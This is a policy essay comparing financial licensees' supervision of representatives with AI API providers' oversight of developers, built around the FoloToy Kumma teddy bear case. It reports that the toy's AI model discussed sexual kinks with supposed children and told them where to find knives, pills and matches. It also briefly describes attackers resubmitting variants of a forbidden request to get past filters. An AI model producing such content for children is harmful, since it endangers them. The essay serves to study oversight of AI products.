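OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't allow children under 13 to use their own chatbots, and Anthropic requires users to be 18, yet a toy can put a similar model in front of a three-year-old. In effect, these companies let their customers do business that they avoid themselves. A reasonable argument for this is that a specialist toymaker can add parental controls and limit the conversation to farm animals and bedtime stories, but the argument only holds if the toymaker does so. Park (2026), writing as PIRG's president, objects to AI companies outsourcing child safety to "third-party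 companies we know nothing about."

### FoloToy

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma. Customers could choose which company's AI model the bear used, and the default was OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported PIRG's tests of Kumma and other AI toys.

Kumma, running GPT-4o, gave tips on kissing. When the researchers kept asking, it explained bondage and teacher-student roleplay in detail, and at one point asked the supposed child which kink would be most fun to explore. In other tests, it told them where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that those tests used a model from the French company Mistral.

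Public sources disagree about which model gave the advice on matches. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, attributes it to GPT-4o. If Landymore is right, the advice came from Mistral's model rather than OpenAI's, and the error would be serious if other companies used the database to decide whom to do business with.

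OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and promised a safety audit of every product. The audit took about a week, and the bear was back on sale by the end of the month, according to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, published by eNCA. FoloToy's website now let owners choose between two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Neither company told Landymore whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

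When PIRG raised the matter again for its March report, FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, and OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Both statements could have been true if FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, which PIRG's sign-up test suggests would have been easy, or had bought access through a reseller. Alternatively, FoloToy's website might have been wrong, and the bear might have been running another model, such as one of those that OpenAI lets anyone download.

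Outsiders couldn't tell from a bear's voice which model wrote its words. FoloToy's invoices would have answered the question, but they were private. OpenAI could have tried buying a bear, saying an unusual sentence to it and searching its own logs for that sentence, but this would have failed if the account had zero data retention or the request went through another company's servers. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) describes a similar problem in December 2025, when OpenAI had to investigate whether another toymaker, Alilo, was using its API at all. The FCA could answer the equivalent question about a financial adviser by checking its register.

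A year later, Kumma was one of the better of the seven toys PIRG tested for its 2026 report. It cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Alilo's plastic bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. The bad publicity and the suspension may have pushed FoloToy to fix its bear, but the company also changed the models it offered, and one toy isn't enough to separate the two effects.

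Shops have since removed some products that AI companies didn't. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's took down listings for toys that PIRG had flagged. Shops have an advantage here because they can see the box, the age range and the price. On 23 November more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that they are safe. The groups and experts had found more than 50 on Amazon's American site, and many of the listings promoted the toy for three-year-olds but gave its age setting as 16 to 18.

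### Cutting off a large customer

OpenAI took more time over the coding tool Cursor. On 29 August 2026 it told SpaceX, which had bought Cursor's maker, that it would end the contract under which Cursor offers OpenAI's models. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) reports a proposed end date of 12 November, which gave SpaceX the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI argued it couldn't trust SpaceX to obey its terms because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

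A toymaker accused of endangering children lost access within days, while Cursor, a large software company, got 75 days. That seems right, because Cursor's roughly one million paying customers needed time to adjust and weren't in danger. But OpenAI sells its own coding tool, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome, whatever its real reasons were. This problem is less common when a licensee drops a representative. A rule that gave providers more power to remove developers would need to let developers appeal to someone other than the provider.

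Cursor's users could also keep using OpenAI's models by opening their own API accounts and entering the keys in Cursor. The cut-off ends OpenAI's relationship with the company, but the product can still run on OpenAI's models. A toymaker could likewise ask parents to open their own accounts, although few would agree.

### Identity checks and special access

OpenAI's early process for admitting API developers was closer to what licensees do. Developers had to register their applications, which OpenAI reviewed before launch. It dropped the registration requirement in November 2022, shortly before it released ChatGPT, and said it would monitor for violations instead. The change made sense because OpenAI would soon have far more developers than it could interview.

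Some checks have come back since, mainly for the strongest models. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted to use certain advanced models through its API. Someone at the organisation submits a government ID, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't support, such as China, wherever the customer is registered. Microsoft has required customers who want weaker content filters on its Azure OpenAI service to apply and explain why.

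There are also special access programmes for work that a model would otherwise refuse to help with. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, where security professionals can verify their identity to get more help with tasks that resemble hacking. The company has a similar programme for life sciences research institutions.

These checks are designed for customers who might use a powerful model to attack a computer network or make a pathogen. They aren't much use against a careless toymaker, who can run a talking teddy bear on an ordinary model that requires no special access. In finance, admission is stricter when clients are more vulnerable, which is why Kession's licence excluded the general public. Providers mostly consider how dangerous the model would be if misused, and consider much less who will be talking to it.

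### What a ban needs in order to hold

If OpenAI bans a toymaker, the ban has to hold when the toymaker signs up again with a new email address. The provider therefore needs to verify the company and the people who control it, because otherwise the same director can register a new company. Checking one employee's passport isn't enough, since another employee could open the next account. Resellers and routers would have to do the same checks or pass the developer's identity on to the provider.

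Requiring identity documents would reduce developers' privacy. A developer building an app for victims of domestic abuse, or for dissidents, has good reasons not to give a passport scan to a company that hackers might break into. Students and hobbyists would also have to hand over documents for projects that no one else will use. Providers sometimes catch people by looking at what they do, without asking for documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company banned although the operators had tried to disguise where they were from. But that took an investigation, and no provider can investigate every developer.

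A cheaper option is to verify only developers who offer the public a product in a sensitive category, such as toys, or whose usage exceeds some volume. The provider in the earlier example has 100,000 developers who each pay $20 a month. If a proper company check costs $50, checking everyone would cost $5 million, about a fifth of a year's revenue, while checking the 1,000 who make products for children would cost $50,000. Developers who had to pay the $50 could afford it, and would probably be more annoyed by the wait for approval. This option relies on developers disclosing their category, so the provider would still need to look for those who don't.

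Verifying a developer's identity at one company doesn't stop the developer from using another company's models. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, FoloToy didn't need to find a new supplier because Kumma already offered a Mistral model. Providers would need something like the Form U5, in which a company that closes an account for a safety violation records the reason and other companies check the record before opening one. Card payments have a private system of this kind. When a bank stops processing a shop's payments because of fraud or similar problems, Mastercard's rules require it to add the shop and its owners to a shared list called MATCH. Other banks consult the list, and entries stay on it for five years.

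Shops on that list can find it very hard to take cards, and a shared list of developers could be just as harsh. A one-person company might lose access to every major model because a classifier misread its murder-mystery game. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) relayed unverified complaints from people who had suddenly lost accounts, some of whom also lost their saved chats. A fair list would record only serious violations that a person had reviewed. It would also tell the developer the reason, allow a reply and an appeal, and delete the entry after a few years. A public body should probably run it, because competitors that agree not to serve someone may be breaking competition law.

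A public register would have helped most with the argument over FoloToy. If FoloToy had been required to list Kumma and its model supplier, and OpenAI had been required to confirm the entry, anyone could have seen whether the two companies were still doing business. Parents could look up a toy before buying it. Shops could refuse to stock unlisted toys, which would give the register some force even if those toys were legal.

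Such a register would let competitors see which supplier a company uses, and perhaps what it is about to launch. It might also put a sole trader's home address online. Both problems are manageable if the register covers only products in sensitive categories that are already on sale to the public, and lists a business contact instead of an address. Registering a product such as a website that summarises recipes would be excessive.

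None of this applies to a toymaker who downloads an open model and runs it on his own server. He has no account for anyone to close, so only the shops, the regulator and the courts can stop him.

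## What the duty to supervise consists of

A licensee has to find out what a representative is doing and act on it, from the time it admits her until it removes her. American broker-dealers have the most detailed rules for this, so their rules best show what supervision involves day to day. British and Australian law set broader standards and leave more of the method to the licensee.

### The routine at an American broker-dealer

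Dana sells shares and investment funds from a small branch office in Ohio. Under the main American rule, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, her firm must assign her to a named supervisor with suitable experience or training. (American firms call a person qualified to supervise a "principal", although in Britain that word means the licensee.) The supervisor can't supervise his own sales, and Dana can't be his boss or decide his pay, unless the firm is too small to avoid this. The firm must also guard against him going easy on her because she brings in a lot of money. It must put all of this in written procedures and update them when the law or its own arrangements change.

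Most of a supervisor's daily work is reading. He reviews Dana's transactions and records that he has done so, but he needn't study each one in detail if the firm has a sensible way of picking out the risky ones. He or his staff also check her emails and letters for complaints, instructions about money and other subjects listed in the rules. The record must show who reviewed which message, when, and what the firm did about any serious problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The review will miss anything Dana discusses with her customers on a private messaging app that the firm can't see.

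Some checks bypass Dana entirely. When a customer's address changes, or money moves from a customer's account to someone else's, the firm must have a way to confirm this with the customer or follow it up. Otherwise a thief could redirect a customer's statements to his own post office box, and neither the customer nor the firm would notice for months. An API provider can't check with end users this way because it doesn't know who they are.

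The firm must also have its branches inspected at least every three years, or every year for offices that supervise other offices. The inspector can't work at the branch or report to anyone who does, again with an exception for very small firms. The inspector tests whether the branch follows the procedures and writes a report, which the firm normally keeps for at least three years. Dana must also attend a compliance meeting every year. If it is an online course, the firm has to make sure that she completes all of it.

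Two more rules deal with whether the supervisory system works. Rule 3120 requires the firm to test its supervisory procedures, fix the ones that fail, and report the results to senior managers at least once a year. Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify every year that the firm has processes for setting, testing and changing its procedures, and that he has met the chief compliance officer to discuss them. He doesn't certify that nobody broke the law, but after signing he will find it hard to argue that he wasn't responsible for compliance.

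FINRA has been relaxing parts of this routine. Since 2024 a pilot programme has let firms inspect many offices remotely. Traders Union's *FINRA board backs four rule changes under modernization push* reports that in June 2026 the board backed making the pilot permanent and updating the rules on supervision. FINRA still had to file the proposals with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which generally has up to 240 days after publication to act on them (FINRA, 2026). In July FINRA also asked for comments on a proposal under which firms would supervise advertising and other public material according to risk, instead of needing a supervisor's approval before using each item (Mayer Brown, 2026).

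These changes would bring the job a little closer to what an API provider could do, because an inspector who never visits the office works mainly from records. But a remote inspector can still phone Dana and ask her to turn on her camera.

### One suspicious trade

Dana's husband has an account at her firm and has only ever bought index funds. One Tuesday he buys $40,000 of shares in a small drug company. On Thursday a larger company offers to buy it for 60% more per share than he paid, a gain of $24,000 for him.

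Rule 3110 requires the firm to look for signs of insider trading in its own accounts, its staff's accounts, and certain accounts of their spouses and children. The firm's software compares trades with company news and flags this trade on Friday. The alert goes to an analyst in the compliance department, who sees that the trader is Dana's husband and tells Dana's supervisor.

The firm must investigate promptly. The analyst finds that the firm's own investment bankers advised on the takeover. She reads Dana's messages, checks who opened the files on the deal, and interviews Dana and the bankers. If a newspaper had reported a rumour about the takeover that Tuesday morning, the analyst would record that innocent explanation and close the case. But suppose Dana admits that a friend on the deal told her about the takeover. The firm suspends them both, later dismisses them, and examines how confidential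 information about the deal reached the sales staff.

Because the firm does investment banking, it must also send FINRA a signed report on these investigations within ten business days of the end of each quarter. The April report therefore lists Dana's case as still open. On Monday 20 April the firm concludes that she broke the law, and it has until the following Monday to report its findings and what action it took against her. Other employers will then learn of the violation from her Form U5.

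When an API provider's software flags a conversation in which a toy bear has told someone where to find matches, an analyst can read the conversation if the provider kept it, and can see which account it came from. But she can't tell whether the user was a four-year-old or the toymaker's engineer testing the filters. To find out, she can only email the address on the account and hope for an honest answer.

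### When the supervisor is at fault

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC punish a firm that "failed reasonably to supervise" someone who broke the securities laws. A related provision lets it suspend or bar individual supervisors, so Dana's supervisor has his career at stake.

The statute gives a supervisor a defence if two conditions are met. First, there must have been procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. Second, the supervisor must have reasonably done what those procedures required of him, without reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring them. Dana's supervisor would probably have this defence if the February alert was the first sign of trouble. If he had dismissed two earlier alerts about her husband without looking into them, he would fail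 the second condition, even if the firm's procedures were good.

This would be a fairly good test for API providers. Suppose a provider asks new developers whether their product is for children, reviews those that answer yes, and samples some of the rest. A toymaker lies on the form, and its talking bear says something terrible in the first week. The provider has a decent defence, unless a consumer group had already sent it recordings of the bear and it did nothing. A provider that published a usage policy but never checked whether anyone followed it would fail the first part of the test, because it had no system for applying the policy.

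One weakness of this section is that the SEC can use it only if the person supervised committed a violation. If Dana's husband had simply been lucky, the SEC couldn't use it, even if nobody at the firm had looked at an alert for a year. FINRA could still discipline the firm for breaking Rule 3110.

### RI Advice and the adviser who skipped the checks

Under section 912A(1)(ca) of Australia's Corporations Act, a licensee must take reasonable steps to make its representatives obey financial services law. Section 961L is similar but covers the duties that advisers owe their clients, such as acting in their best interests. Unlike the American provision, section 961L doesn't require the regulator to prove that a representative broke the law. A licensee that did everything one could reasonably expect isn't in breach because of an adviser's unexpected misconduct.

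The courts have had to work out what steps the duty requires. The most detailed account of what can go wrong is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (2021). RI Advice, then owned by the bank ANZ, had about 170 advisers. In May 2013 it took on John Doyle, who had worked in the industry since about 1967. Like other new advisers, he had to send each piece of written advice to a team at ANZ for approval before giving it to the client, which RI called "pre-vetting".

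Doyle managed about $80 million of clients' money, yet by early September he had submitted only a handful of documents. An RI employee, Ms Collins, suspected that he was bypassing the checks. She asked him about it and found him "not forthcoming". She raised concerns with the head of compliance at ANZ's wealth business, but the suspicion apparently never reached RI's chief executive. Doyle was giving clients advice that nobody had vetted. He recommended one complicated investment, which wasn't on RI's list of approved products, to at least 21 of them.

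Justice Moshinsky found that RI had no adequate way to check whether advisers were submitting all their advice, so an adviser could avoid vetting by not submitting it. RI also could not reliably tell whether advisers were selling unapproved products. It reviewed files later, but only five at a time. If Doyle had 200 files and 21 involved the unapproved investment, a random sample of five would miss all 21 about 57% of the time. Comparing a list of his sales with the list of approved products would have found all 21.

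RI's sales reports should also have worried it. Its senior managers received them weekly from at least June 2014, and in some weeks they showed Doyle as the top seller, with more than $1 million in sales. Only part of that was existing clients moving their money to a new platform. Someone who sells that much while submitting almost no advice for approval is probably skipping the approval. API providers have similar information in their billing records. If a developer says its app is still in private testing but buys ten million requests a month, the provider should ask why.

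RI also undermined its own test. It hired a consultant, for up to $100,000, to help Doyle with his paperwork, and she drafted some of the documents that were supposed to show whether he was competent. RI earned less than $20,000 a year in fees from his practice, but other companies in the ANZ group made money from the products its advisers sold, which may help to explain why RI was so patient with him.

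In February 2015 reviewers found that none of the eight files they selected had been vetted, and Doyle got the worst possible rating. RI put him on a watch list and back on pre-vetting, the process he had already evaded. He got the worst rating again in June. RI then gave him six months' notice, later extended to a year, and suspended only part of his authority in the meantime. The judge held that RI should have stopped him from advising altogether. He also rejected the argument that a large business needs a different standard of supervision, and he treated the ANZ team's failures as RI's own.

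The judge rejected some of ASIC's arguments, however. He found that RI didn't have to search through long commission statements not designed for compliance work, and that an extra round of vetting would have been adequate if Doyle had been submitting all his advice. The licensee has to take reasonable steps, not the best possible ones. The court later ordered RI to pay $6 million and Doyle $80,000 (Patron 2022).

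### RM Capital and the referral fees

RI didn't know what its adviser was doing, whereas RM Capital, a small licensee in Perth, knew about the payments that got it into trouble but didn't work out that they might be illegal.

In 2013 the licensee RM Capital appointed as its representative SMSF Club, which advised people who wanted to run their own pension funds. A property company paid SMSF Club $5,000, or another agreed amount, each time one of the property company's clients used SMSF Club to set up a structure for buying a property through the property company. Australia had just banned payments that could reasonably be expected to influence the advice given to ordinary clients, and licensees had to take reasonable steps to stop their representatives from accepting them. SMSF Club's director had mentioned a possible "kick back" in an email before his appointment. RM Capital approved the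 arrangement anyway, and for well over a year the fees went through its own accounts and it kept a share.

In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v R M Capital Pty Ltd* (2024), Justice Jackson of the Federal Court of Australia explained that the test of reasonable steps is whether all the licensee's steps, taken together, were reasonable given the risks it knew about or should have noticed. Neither side can win by pointing to a single sensible step that the licensee took or failed to take. The court can consider cost and difficulty, and an experienced representative with a clean record may need less supervision. But the licensee's own misunderstanding of the law is no excuse.

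RM Capital had a compliance committee, outside consultants and a list of approved products, but its policy on the banned payments was still a draft, and the draft misstated the law. When consultants checked SMSF Club's files in July 2014, they learned that the director believed he could deal with a banned payment by disclosing it to the client. Nobody corrected him, and the next file review, two years later, did not cover banned payments.

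The judge then listed the minimum steps RM Capital should have taken. It should have adopted a clear written policy and explained it to new representatives. Before approving a product, it should have asked what the promoter was paying, taken legal advice if in doubt, and refused the product if the payment was illegal. Each year, it should have issued reminders, checked randomly chosen files, and asked about payments. Because SMSF Club was a known risk, RM Capital should have checked it about every six months.

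The judge saw no evidence for ASIC's argument that auditing advice would help to reveal banned payments, because a file of advice is unlikely to show who paid the adviser. Supervisors therefore have to use checks that could reveal the problem they are looking for.

RM Capital had about 39 individual and 17 corporate representatives, and its pre-tax profit in those three years was never much above $256,000. The judge said that a licensee that can't supervise all its representatives should have fewer of them. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v R M Capital Pty Ltd* (2025), he called its conduct "grossly negligent" in December 2025. ASIC's *Federal Court orders $925,000 in penalties against RM Capital and SMSF Club* gives the licensee's share as $575,000, more than twice its pre-tax profit in the best of those years.

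Neither judge would have much sympathy for an API provider that argued that its 100,000 developers were too many to supervise. The provider could argue that most of them pose very little risk and need little supervision, and the RM Capital judgment leaves room for that argument.

### Supervising someone else's computers

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (2022), a second case against RI Advice, concerned the security of its advisers' computer systems. It is probably the closest that licensee law has come to the supervision of somebody else's technology. RI's representatives owned their own practices and ran their own systems, which held copies of clients' passports and driving licences. There were nine security incidents between 2014 and 2020. In one, a hacker took over an adviser's email account and asked five clients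 for money, and one of them sent about $50,000. In the worst, an intruder had access to a practice's server for several months and compromised the personal information of several thousand people.

Investigators found out-of-date antivirus software, missing backups and shared passwords. RI had offered training, written about security in its newsletter and put security terms in its contracts, but it admitted that this wasn't enough. It learned of the worst incident in May 2018 and then hired outside experts, who helped it develop security standards and went through them with each adviser's practice. Most practices met most of the standards by August 2021. RI admitted that this had taken too long, and Justice Rofe declared that it had broken the law from May 2018 to August 2021.

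RI's failure to supervise computers counted against it as a licensee, although it neither owned nor ran them. Its relevant duties were to have adequate risk management and to do everything necessary to ensure that the services were provided efficiently, honestly and fairly. ASIC and RI had agreed on the facts and the orders, so the judge didn't have to decide how much security would have been enough. She said a court should decide this by asking what a qualified expert would consider adequate, rather than what the public would expect. She also accepted that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. RI paid no penalty, but it had to hire an expert to identify any further measures needed, and then had to carry out those measures. It also had to pay $750,000 towards ASIC's costs.

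An API provider could copy RI's eventual solution by publishing security and safety standards for toymakers, paying for or requiring tests of each toy by an independent firm, and suspending those that fail. This would work much better for a few hundred toymakers than for 100,000 developers of all kinds. Most developers today get something closer to RI's first approach from a provider, which was contract terms and a newsletter.

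### Annual reviews in Britain

Since the FCA tightened its rules in December 2022, a British licensee has had to review each representative's activities, finances and suitability at least once a year. It must also write an annual, board-approved assessment of how well it oversees them. If it has reason to believe that a representative is no longer suitable, it must take immediate steps to put things right or end the contract. A British licensee would find it hard to defend letting an adviser like Doyle keep working for a year after two failed reviews.

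The contract with the representative must also give the licensee's auditors access to the representative's books and let the FCA visit the premises. Without this access, an annual review would depend on what the representative chose to send.

### What a supervisor needs

All these routines take some things for granted that a licensee usually has and an API provider often lacks.

A licensee knows who its representatives are. Rule 3110 requires the firm to assign each of them to a supervisor, which it can do only because it has a list of them. When Ms Collins became suspicious, she could ask Doyle directly and learn something from his evasiveness. An API provider may have only a company name and an email address, and the person who wrote the system prompt may be a freelancer who left months ago.

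A licensee also knows what its representative is supposed to be doing. RI's reviewers could mark a file as bad because the law sets out what an adviser must find out about a client, and RI had a list of products its advisers could sell. An API provider's reviewer who reads an explanation of how to sharpen a knife can't judge it until she knows whether it came from a cooking app or a talking toy bear. Developers would have to describe their products to the provider and keep the descriptions up to date. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a good conversation between a toy and a four-year-old.

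Supervisors need records and the right to inspect them. American firms keep their representatives' business messages, and British contracts give firms access to their representatives' books. Under zero data retention, an API provider agrees not to keep comparable records of a customer's use. RM Capital's case shows that the type of record also matters, because a complete set of conversations may omit the fact that would reveal the problem.

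A supervisor has to understand the work. Dana's supervisor must be qualified, and in practice will often have sold investments himself. An API provider's staff know a great deal about language models, but its customers may be making toys, sorting medical records or drafting wills. No provider can be an expert in all of that. It could hire experts, as RI did for cybersecurity, but the Australian judges would still hold it responsible for the experts' mistakes.

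Finally, the supervisor must be able and willing to impose penalties. A provider can close an account or turn on a stricter filter within minutes, faster than anything RI managed. But the penalty is weaker because a suspended toymaker can switch to another company's model, as FoloToy could. RI had all the power it needed over Doyle and still didn't stop him from advising for another year. The judge accepted that RI extended his notice partly to keep access to his client files while it investigated and put things right. He left open whether RI also wanted to help sell Doyle's business to another firm in its network. API providers also have a commercial reason to hesitate. They earn more from the customers who use them most, so the developers most in need of supervision may be the ones a provider least wants to lose.

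## What an API provider can see and control

Doyle gave advice without showing it to anyone, and RI Advice didn't know how much. A provider whose model generates everything a toy bear says doesn't have that problem, because its own servers produce every answer. But it lacks most of the other information a supervisor would want about the bear.

### One request from the bear

A child asks the bear whether she can eat the berries in the garden. The provider's servers receive her question, the system prompt, and usually the conversation so far, which the toymaker's software resends each time because the model doesn't remember it. If the software looked up poisonous plants in a database and added the results, the provider receives those too. The provider also records which account made the request, when, and how much text went in and out, and it has the payer's billing details.

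The provider can't see the box, which says the bear is for ages three and up, or the advertisement promising parents an hour's peace. It doesn't know that the child is four unless somebody mentions it, and it doesn't know what else was in the database. The software might shorten the answer before the bear speaks it and lose the warning at the end, and the provider's records don't show whether the child ate the berries.

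Her voice would be a clue to her age, but the provider typically receives only text. It would receive the recording if the toymaker also bought transcription from it. OpenAI, however, keeps no abuse-monitoring logs of the recordings it transcribes, though by default it keeps such logs of most other requests for up to 30 days.

### Working out who the customers are

An API provider knows its accounts, but an account may be little more than an email address and a payment card. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that if she were in an AI company's position, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for kids.

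A provider could build much of that list without asking anyone, because a system prompt often describes the product. A typical one might begin "You are Barnaby, a gentle bear who talks to children aged three to six." A program could search for phrases like that using little computing power, because an application with a million conversations may have only one system prompt. A toymaker could avoid the search by telling the model to "speak simply and cheerfully" without mentioning children, but careless toymakers have no reason to do that, and they are probably much more common than devious ones.

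Developers who buy access through another company are harder to identify. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require platforms to get approval before giving other firms direct access to OpenAI's models. Routing services would normally need this approval, but a toymaker wouldn't, because the rule exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features.

Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes how a platform can register its end customers, including companies to which it resells access to Anthropic's model, Claude. The platform can then label each request with the customer it is for. These profiles are something like the list of salespeople that an American broker-dealer must keep, but the platform fills them in and Anthropic doesn't verify the details. The platform can also send a customer to a verification portal.

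### Rules about things the provider can't watch

Providers' usage policies give their reviewers a standard to judge conversations by. For example, OpenAI's policy forbids exposing minors to age-inappropriate content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to developers, to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and to the end users of applications built on it.

Both companies require customers to supply some of the expertise that their own reviewers lack. If an application recommends a medical treatment, an investment or a legal step, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before the recipient sees it. The recipient must also be told that AI helped produce it. OpenAI bans tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

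These rules closely resemble RI's pre-vetting, except that the review they require happens after the answer has left the provider's servers. In the carers' app, the provider's log would show a question about two drugs and the model's answer, but not whether a pharmacist had checked the answer or the app had put it straight on the carer's screen. To find out, the provider would have to ask for the pharmacist's records or try the app.

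For products that children use, Anthropic expects developers to add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, and it may supply a child-safety system prompt. It says it will audit these developers periodically and can close the accounts of those who have many violations and don't improve. This is the closest either company's published rules come to a licensee's supervision of its representatives. But Anthropic's published enforcement figures don't include how many audits it has done or what they found.

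Providers also miss most of the information that complaints could give them. A client who is unhappy with her adviser can look up the licensee and write to it. Anthropic's policy requires a chatbot to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not which company's AI it is. Most parents with a complaint about a chatbot in a toy bear will therefore send it to the toymaker, which has little reason to pass it on to the provider.

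### Warnings, blocks and bans

Classifiers do most of the daily monitoring by scoring each request. A provider can respond to a bad score in several ways, some gentler and quicker than any response available to a licensee.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it added a process for requests that seek hazardous information. If an organisation's requests repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If these requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It can also hold back an answer while it runs more checks. Developers can choose to attach a code to each request identifying the user who sent it, so OpenAI can block that user without cutting off the rest of the application. The developer has to stop a blocked user from opening another account.

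OpenAI currently applies its blocks on individual users to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A toy bear that talked about sex would instead fall under its general rules, and OpenAI would consider how serious the violation was and whether it had happened before. A person may review what the classifiers flag.

Anthropic can warn a customer, slow or limit its access, suspend it, or close the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (updated July 2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (2025 edition).

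An almost eightfold rise in six months might mean much better detection, many more users or a flood of automated sign-ups. The figures don't separate developers from people using Claude's own app or include the reasons for the bans. Banning a spammer with 10,000 throwaway accounts adds 10,000 to the total, while banning a toymaker with 10,000 bears in children's bedrooms adds one. The total also doesn't show whether Anthropic is as willing to ban a customer that spends $10 million a year as one that spends $20 a month.

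Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and less than 0.4% of bans. The share of bans that were mistaken could be well above 0.4%, because some people who lose an account unfairly don't appeal.

Providers also publish accounts of their larger investigations. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, about two a month. Most were run by governments, scammers or hackers. Chat logs can be revealing because people tell a chatbot things they would hide from an investigator. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose operators had ChatGPT polish work reports about their own precautions against discovery.

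But the first clue often comes from someone other than the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that started OpenAI's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia. WhatsApp could see messages arriving from the scammers, while OpenAI could see only requests for help with writing. For toys, the equivalent outsiders are shops, parents and consumer groups.

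### One million applications

Suppose a provider has one million applications on its platform, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) seriously break its rules. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are assumptions, because providers don't appear to publish the real ones.

The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 bad applications. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 good ones, which is 9,990. Only about 9% of the 10,940 flags are right, even though the detector catches 95% of the bad applications, because there are so many more good ones.

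Now suppose the provider uses the same detector only on children's products. There are 10,000 of them, and 300 are in breach.

| Applications checked | Number | In breach | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Children's products only | 10,000 | 300 | 285 | 97 | 75% |

The detector is the same, but a flag is much more likely to be correct because breaches are 30 times as common in this group. The drawback is that the provider doesn't check the other 700 bad applications at all. It also has to know which products are for children, so the list Cross wanted is more useful than a moderately better classifier.

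A provider can also reduce false alarms by testing every flagged application a second time. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the applications that failed both would be real breaches. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because a murder-mystery game that looks violent to one classifier will probably look violent to the next.

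The 1% figure also leaves out how the provider turns a classifier's scores for individual requests into a judgement about the application. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. A harmless application that sends 50,000 requests a month would get about five false flags a month, and more than 99% of such applications would get at least one. It therefore makes sense to act only on repeated flags, as OpenAI does. But a small toymaker whose bears send 300 requests a month might never get enough flags to be noticed, however bad those few conversations are.

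The provider's response to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. Closing every flagged account in the first example would shut down 9,990 innocent businesses to stop 950 guilty ones, but waiting for a person to review each account would let the 950 continue in the meantime. A sensible compromise is to apply a stricter filter to a flagged application immediately and have a person decide about the account later. An innocent developer would have some harmless answers blocked for a few days, an inconvenience that wouldn't put them out of business. A licensee has few options this mild for dealing with a suspect representative.

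### Where the provider loses sight

**Zero data retention.** Hospitals, banks and law firms often can't let an outside company keep copies of what they send, so they ask for zero data retention. According to OpenAI's documentation, customers need OpenAI's approval for this and become responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. OpenAI also offers "modified abuse monitoring", which likewise keeps content out of the abuse logs.

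Even when a provider has agreed not to keep exchanges, its classifiers can score each one as it passes through. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results, and its *API and data retention* says it may keep flagged content for up to two years despite the agreement. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report.

A provider that deletes each request after checking it can't compare it with later ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore stored prompts and outputs for 30 days for its most capable models, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. OpenAI took a different approach in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention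 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of the activity it finds.

Many of Anthropic's customers objected to the 30-day rule, and Anthropic has since designed a similar arrangement. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers will be able to store the logs in their own cloud accounts, and that automated systems will send any warnings to the customer's staff. Until this is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows some customers to use several of these models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications.

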